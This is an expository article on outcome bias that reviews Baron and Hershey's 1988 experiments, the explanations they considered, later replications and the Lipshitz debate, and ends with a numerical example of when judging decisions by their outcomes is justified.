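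The willingness measure has a weakness, because a subject who imagines having just won $40 may not mind paying a dollar or two. Baron and Hershey also asked directly what subjects thought of the student as a decision maker, and 88 of the 111 answered "average for this class". Of the other 23, 10 had read about wins, and 6 of them rated the student above average and 4 below. The remaining 13 had read about losses, and 2 rated the student above average and 11 below. This difference was also significant (p < .05), though it rests on few people, and most of it comes from subjects rating the loser below average. Only one subject whose willingness had changed with the outcome gave the outcome as a reason, writing "She still beat the odds". Many said it was impossible to judge because everything was luck.

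### A useful rule applied too widely

Baron and Hershey considered several explanations for the bias but tested only one of them, the salience explanation. For the others they relied on argument and on what subjects wrote. (Perceived norms, another candidate, came up in later research.)

Baron and Hershey's main suggestion was that people overextend the rule that bad results come from bad decisions. They added that people might learn the rule rigidly by seeing others punished when reasonable decisions turn out badly. Some subjects in Experiment 4 and its pilot did defend using outcomes, on the ground that a result indicates how well someone decided. But the published averages came from a different group, who thought outcomes should not count. Baron and Hershey thought the same ideas probably influenced both groups, which is plausible, but nobody in the second group had endorsed the rule.

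Experiment 5 fits this explanation well. A person who applies the rule automatically would trust the winner without working out what a red card implies about the deck. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, found that people attribute success and failure too strongly to skill or effort and underestimate chance, which suggests that the underlying habit is broad. But no experiment in the 1988 paper varied how subjects had learned the rule or how reliable it was, so the explanation remained a suggestion.

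Other comments in Experiment 4 and its pilot had less to do with evidence. One subject wrote, "I don't respect doctors who are responsible for people's death", and added that "should" was irrelevant because respect is personal. Baron and Hershey described this as a kind of naturalistic fallacy, in which people treat a reaction as justified because it comes naturally. That might explain why some people defend the bias, but it doesn't explain where the reaction comes from.

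### The test of salience

According to the salience explanation, an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. After a patient dies, the risk of death stands out, even when the judge tries to reconsider the decision as if the result were unknown. In his work on hindsight bias, Fischhoff had similarly found that the facts subjects considered relevant depended on the outcome they had heard.

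In Experiments 2 and 3, after rating each decision, students rated the importance of four arguments on a scale from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 30 (decisive on its own). In the surgery cases, two arguments favored operating and two opposed it. One argument for it was that the operation might succeed, which would be better than ten more years with the illness, and one against it was that the patient might die, which would be worse. Baron and Hershey subtracted the total rating of the arguments against the decision from the total for those in favor, then compared the results for good and bad outcomes.

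In a made-up example, a student might give the favorable arguments 25 and 10 and the unfavorable ones 15 and 5 after a success, for a net total of 15. After a death, the same student might give the favorable arguments 20 and 10 and the unfavorable ones 25 and 5, for a net total of 0. This 15-point drop would support the salience explanation.

They did the same with desirability ratings, in case the outcome changed how good or bad the possible results seemed. A student who had read about a successful operation might rate ten more years with pain as less desirable, which would strengthen the case for operating. The table gives each shift's t statistic, the average shift divided by its standard error. With samples of this size, a value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

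| Cases | Rating of the decision | Importance of arguments | Desirability of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, physician decides | 3.15 | 3.61 | 3.13 |
| Surgery, patient decides | 2.21 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Cancer test | 3.80 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Gambles, outcome that occurred | 5.40 | 3.30 | 1.64 |
| Gambles, foregone outcome | 4.15 | 1.23 | 0.67 |

The outcome affected the ratings of decisions in all five sets of cases, but it affected the importance of the arguments in only two: physicians' surgery decisions and gambles the man actually took. It clearly affected desirability only for the physicians' surgery decisions.

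The split between physicians and patients is odd because the stories differed only in who decided, and a death should make the risk of surgery equally vivid in both. Baron and Hershey said they could not explain it. They considered whether some students had realized that the cancer test was never worth doing, which might account for the lack of a shift in the cancer test case. But students rated ordering the test well above skipping it, and the idea would not have explained the patients' surgery decisions either.

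Each experiment had about 40 students, which may have been too few to detect a small effect. The two positive results on importance are also less decisive than they look, because students rated the arguments after rating the decision. A student who had just rated a physician's decision poorly may then have called the risk of death important to be consistent. Baron and Hershey concluded that salience could explain only part of the bias, and even that assumes that the arguments influenced the ratings of the decision, not the reverse.

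A bad outcome might also remind people that the decision maker could have looked for other options or gathered more information. The same is true after a good outcome, but people are less likely to think of it then. This might contribute to the bias in everyday life, but it can't explain the bias in the gambling experiments, because the man had only two options and there was nothing more to find out.

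### Luck as a personal trait

Some people may believe that others are reliably lucky, as if those people could sense which choice would work out. Given this mistaken belief, it makes sense to treat a single win as evidence about the person who chose, and to trust the winner with the next choice. One subject, defending the use of outcomes to predict competence, wrote that a good outcome shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

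Baron and Hershey said they had not tested this explanation directly. They cited Ellen Langer's 1975 finding that people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket when they had picked the number themselves. Langer thought these people were confusing chance with skill, and Baron and Hershey suggested that the imagined skill might be something like clairvoyance.

Later experiments with real money show that many people bet on luck continuing. In *The Price of Luck* (2013), Bou, Brandts and colleagues had 20 finance students in Barcelona guess five coin tosses each while 28 classmates watched. The classmates then had €10 to bet on further guesses. Their bets started on the worst guesser, and they could say how much they would pay to move them to the best one. The switch was worth nothing, since nobody can predict a fair coin, but 23 of the 28 offered to pay for it. On average they offered €0.50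 to move from a guesser with no correct guesses to one with one, and €2.98 to move to one with five. Brandts and Guillén (2016), describing this work with their co-authors, reported that a strong bias toward the more successful guesser also appeared when the price was fixed.

This resembles Experiment 5, except that the guessers had no decks to choose between, so the classmates had no reasoning to evaluate. It is therefore better evidence that people treat luck as lasting. But it is only indirect evidence about why the Pennsylvania students rated decisions by their outcomes, because someone can give a losing gamble a lower rating without expecting the gambler to lose again.

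Streaks can have the same effect even when there is no visible person to credit. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, gave 378 students in Thailand and Singapore sealed envelopes containing predictions of five coin flips. The students supplied the coins and took turns flipping them. Before each flip they could pay to open the envelope, or wait and open it for free afterwards. Among those who bought nothing in the first round and had since seen only correct predictions, the share who paid rose from about 9% in the second round to 43% in the fifth. Among students who had seen both correct and incorrect predictions, only about 1% to 4% paid. The 43% figure is imprecise because only 23 students in the whole experiment got four correct predictions in a row.

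### Doubts about the stated odds

After a run of correct predictions, the students who bought them may have wondered whether somebody had real information about the outcomes, rather than thinking about luck. They did not know who had written the predictions or how. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested this with 750 participants, some of whom learned that the predictions came from a random process. Those participants were less willing to pay after a correct streak, so part of the earlier demand probably came from not knowing how the predictions were made. The information had much less effect when participants got a prediction in return for a donation to charity, perhaps because they hoped a good deed would keep the streak going.

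Subjects in the surgery cases could have had similar doubts about the 8% risk. Such doubts are harder to sustain with the roulette wheel in Experiment 3, and the bias was large there, so disbelief is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But subjects could still have doubted the wheel. A sensible person would question the odds in a prize letter from a property seller, and a student who ignored the instruction that the wheel was fair could take a loss as a sign that the 80% was false. Asking subjects what they thought the chances had been would have tested this, but none of the five experiments included that question.

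## Later tests, and the dispute over when outcomes should count

In the 1988 surgery experiments, a subject rating the failed operation could remember the rating they had given the successful one. Aiyer and colleagues removed that possibility by showing each person a single version. They repeated the heart case online with 692 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They also preregistered the study, putting their main hypotheses and planned analyses on public record before collecting the data. Each participant read that either the physician or the patient had chosen the operation and that it had either succeeded or failed, then rated the decision on the scale from Experiment 1, from 3 to -3.

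| Who decided | Success | Failure | Difference | d | Difference in 1988 | d in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The bias appeared whether the physician or the patient made the decision. The original heart case had provided only weak evidence of it for patients. Physicians and patients got almost the same rating after a success, but physicians got lower ratings than patients after a failure. Some participants explained their rating by saying that the patient should have made the choice. This objection applies equally whether or not the operation works, yet 29 of the 175 people who read about a physician's failure raised it, compared with 16 of the 177 who read about a physician's success.

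### Why the effect sizes are hard to compare

The new values of d are roughly two and four times the old ones, but this doesn't mean the bias was two or four times as strong, because d depends on how much people disagree with each other as well as on the gap between the two averages. For physicians, the gap grew by about half while d doubled. The online participants agreed with each other more than the Pennsylvania students had, especially after a success, where the standard deviation was 0.84, compared with 1.62 in Aiyer and colleagues' figures for the original study. With the 1988 spread, a gap of 1.36 points would give a d of only about 0.80.

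The change of design also makes the effect sizes hard to compare. In 1988 the same people gave both ratings, so remembering their earlier answers may have shrunk the gap, and there are several ways to calculate d from such ratings. *Reply to 2nd R&R decision letter review*, the replication team's published response to the journal's editor, concludes that effect sizes from the two kinds of design are best not compared. The team counted the replication a success because the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as in 1988.

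Other features of the new study could have enlarged the gap. Participants rated one case instead of fifteen, and before rating it they had to answer four questions about the story correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the outcome or hinted that it was supposed to matter. But participants who saw the failure version read only that the operation "failed", not that the man died, which should if anything have made the bad outcome seem milder.

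The published confidence intervals for d, 0.94 to 1.26 for physicians and 0.62 to 0.93 for patients, look too narrow. The standard formula gives these intervals for a comparison of all 692 participants, but each comparison used only about half of them. The correct intervals should be roughly 0.87 to 1.33 and 0.55 to 0.99, which are still far from zero.

Neither the replication nor the original study included a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell from them whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. In the replication, ratings of physicians varied almost twice as much after a failure as after a success. Failure may have sharply lowered some people's ratings and left others unchanged, but confirming that would require a group told no outcome.

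### What most people would have done

Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether most people in this situation would go ahead with the operation. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was 4.04 when the operation succeeded and 3.78 when it failed. In an exploratory analysis they had not preregistered, this measure, which they call perceived norms, statistically accounted for about 15% of the outcome's effect on ratings. Participants' views on how responsible the decision maker was, and on whether outcomes should count, accounted for essentially none of it.

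On this explanation, a success makes the operation seem like the normal choice, and people approve of normal choices. But every participant answered the question about other people after rating the decision. Someone who had just called the operation a mistake may have inferred that most people would avoid it, so the rating could have influenced the perceived norm rather than the reverse. The two questions are also close in meaning. Aiyer and colleagues treat the result as an early indication that needs replication, which seems right.

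### A failure with better odds

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) has a much larger sample of 2,058 Americans, who answered more than 500 questions over several weeks in early 2025. One item was the heart case with the physician deciding. Participants rated the decision 1.66 on average after a success and 0.88 after a death. They rated the same version again about four weeks later, which provides a check on how stable their answers are. The averages were then 1.64 and 1.04.

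The two versions also differed in risk. According to the appendix, the successful operation kills 8% of the people who have it, and the unsuccessful one kills 2%. Toubia and colleagues confirm this difference in their main text, where they note that people preferred the successful decision despite its greater risk.

With a 2% risk of death, the man can expect 0.98 × 15 = 14.7 more years, compared with 13.8 at a risk of 8%. If he rates ten years with pain at 95, on a scale where death is 0 and a successful operation is 100, he should accept the safer operation and refuse the riskier one. Someone who ignored the outcome should therefore have rated the decision that ended in death, which carried the 2% risk, at least as high as the other, and probably higher. Participants instead rated it 0.78 points lower. The item is a stricter test than the original because the difference in risk favored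 the decision that ended in death.

The comparison is also harder to interpret, because the risk and the outcome changed together. If people gave the physician some credit for the lower risk, then 0.78 understates the effect of the outcome by an unknown amount. A death is also more surprising at a 2% risk than at 8%, so a participant who distrusted the stated figure had more reason to suspect that this patient was in unusually poor health.

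Toubia and colleagues also had a language model simulate each participant. On this item, the simulated participants all rated the decision favorably, and their ratings did not differ significantly between success and failure.

### Whether hindsight bias carries the effect

Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities to try to stop outcomes from affecting evaluations through hindsight bias, leaving only the direct effect. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, allowed both effects and tried to measure them.

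About two weeks after the 2012 London Olympics ended, 123 people in Britain and 159 in Germany answered a survey. They rated how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable the result had been, and how good the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London was, all on scales from 1 to 4. People who thought the Games had gone better also rated the decision higher, with correlations of .46 in Britain and .36 in Germany.

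If hindsight bias carried the effect, a respondent who liked the Games would come to feel that their success had been predictable, and would then praise the committee for choosing the obvious winner. The strength of this route is the product of its two steps. In Britain, each extra point for the Games went with 0.29 more points of foreseeability, and each point of foreseeability went with 0.15 more points for the decision:

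0.29 × 0.15 ≈ 0.04

The direct effect was 0.60 points in Britain. In Germany, the direct effect was 0.57 points and the indirect effect was 0.03. Neither country's indirect effect was statistically significant, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the British one was only 0.14. But people who thought a good result had been foreseeable did rate the decision higher, regardless of how much they had liked the Games.

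Blank and colleagues conclude that the outcome and its apparent foreseeability can affect evaluations independently, though they expect this to vary from case to case. But their data are correlational, and a Londoner who had wanted the Games from the start would probably have praised both the event and the decision, regardless of how the Games went. The survey also had no comparison group of people who did not know how the Games had gone, so it measured how foreseeable the result felt but not how much hindsight had distorted that feeling. And respondents knew much less than the committee had known in 2005, so some of them may reasonably have treated a successful Games as a sign that the committee had researched its decision well. The result is consistent with a direct effect of outcomes, but the roulette wheel in Experiment 3 is stronger evidence.

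Blank and colleagues also point out that "decision" can mean either the process of choosing or the whole event, including its outcome. The answers to their questions seemed to divide along these lines. Answers about whether the committee's choice was transparent, fair and responsible correlated somewhat more strongly with one another than with answers about whether it was a good decision overall.

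### By whose standards is it an error?

This ambiguity matters for the 1988 paper's claim that people who judge by outcomes are violating a standard they accept themselves. Seven of eight students rejected outcomes as a criterion after Experiment 1, but only 44 of 705 people did so in the online replication (counted before exclusions). The average answer in the replication was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant the outcome definitely should count.

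So most of the online participants were not contradicting themselves. If they were wrong, they were wrong by the standard of the normative argument, which they may never have heard and might not accept. In this study, the evidence that people err by their own standards comes only from the 44.

Those 44 did show the bias. Their ratings of the decision averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64). When Aiyer and colleagues put the excluded participants back in, the gap was 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 1.50). The 44 participants' gap was about two thirds of the gap in the whole sample, but it would have been zero if they had applied the rule they endorsed. The group is small and the interval is wide, but people's stated views about outcomes seem to have only a limited influence on their ratings. (The article's discussion section mistakenly describes the 44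 as the people who thought outcomes were important.)

Perhaps so few people rejected outcomes this time because each had seen only one ending. Being able to compare endings may matter more than intelligence. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found that many thinking biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article summarizing this research, lists outcome bias among the effects that are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version.

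The wording of the question may have contributed too. Aiyer and colleagues asked whether participants should "take the outcome into account in evaluating the decisions". Someone could agree because they were thinking of the decision as a whole event, or of the outcomes that the physician had to weigh beforehand. Others may have thought that the failure revealed something about what the physician knew. The story gave the 8% risk but left open whether the physician knew anything else.

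The 1988 claim therefore seems sound for people who have compared the two versions and concluded that the outcome should not count, but it has much less support as a claim about the general public. For everyone else, whether judging by outcomes is an error depends on whether they learned anything new from the outcome.

### The exchange with Lipshitz

Baron and Hershey had already argued about this with Raanan Lipshitz in the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*. The first piece was Hershey and Baron's "Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?" (1992). As Lipshitz summarizes it, they criticized research on judgment by outcomes for not establishing that such judgment is a bias. The best argument for this criticism is the one they had made in 1988, that lower ratings after a failure may reflect a sensible inference if the decision maker knew something the judge does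 not.

Lipshitz (1995) made two points in a reply titled *Judgment by Outcomes: Why Is It Interesting?* One was that the criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that if A leads to B, and B has happened, then A must have happened too. For decisions, this presumably means that although bad decisions tend to produce bad outcomes, it doesn't follow that a bad outcome probably came from a bad decision.

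Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. This is reasonable, because a surgeon deciding whether to accept a risky patient needs to know how colleagues will react to a death, whether or not the reaction would be fair. The finding that failures count against physicians more than against patients is useful to that surgeon. Blank and colleagues similarly write of outcome "effects" to avoid prejudging the matter. But the criticism still applies to anyone who calls the effect a bias.

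Hershey and Baron's rejoinder, *Judgment by outcomes: When is it warranted?*, appeared on the page after Lipshitz's reply. As the title suggests, they were still asking when people may judge by outcomes.

### A numerical example

An invented example helps test whether judging decisions by their outcomes is a fallacy. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 decisions to operate, of which 80% are good. Good decisions turn out badly 8% of the time, and bad ones 30% of the time. An auditor sees only the outcomes.

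| Result | Good decisions | Bad decisions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation fails | 64 | 60 | 52% |
| Operation succeeds | 736 | 140 | 84% |

Lipshitz's warning applies here. An auditor who concluded from each failure that the decision had been bad would be wrong slightly more often than right, because good decisions are so much more common. But it would also be a mistake to ignore the failure, which should lower the auditor's confidence that the decision was good from 80% to about 52%. This inference is valid as long as bad decisions fail more often than good ones, and the size of the drop depends on the failure rates and on how common good decisions are.

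The resulting shift in ratings can be large. If the auditor rates a good decision 2 and a bad one -2, and weights those ratings by their probabilities, a success gets 1.36 and a failure 0.06. That gap of 1.30 points is nearly as big as the one for physicians in the online replication, yet it involves no bias. The numbers are invented, so the close match is a coincidence, but the example shows that we can't tell from the size of a gap whether the raters were reasoning badly.

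Now suppose the auditor reads the file for one operation and learns everything the physician knew, including that the risk of death was 8%. The auditor may still be only 80% sure that operating was right, because that depends on how much the patient minded living in pain. But the operation was just as likely to kill him either way:

(0.80 × 0.08) / (0.80 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.08) = 80%

His death doesn't change the auditor's confidence, so lowering the rating is now a mistake unless the auditor has some reason to doubt the file.

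The studies differ in how close they come to this second situation. In Experiment 4 of the 1988 paper, Baron and Hershey told subjects that they had all the relevant information the physician had, and still found a modest effect. The stories in the two online studies made it easier for participants to imagine that the physician had missed a warning sign. Hershey and Baron's criticism of other people's research therefore applies, to some extent, to the replications of their own. Such suspicions could also help explain why failures lowered ratings of physicians more than ratings of patients, since a physician is more likely to have known something that the story left out.
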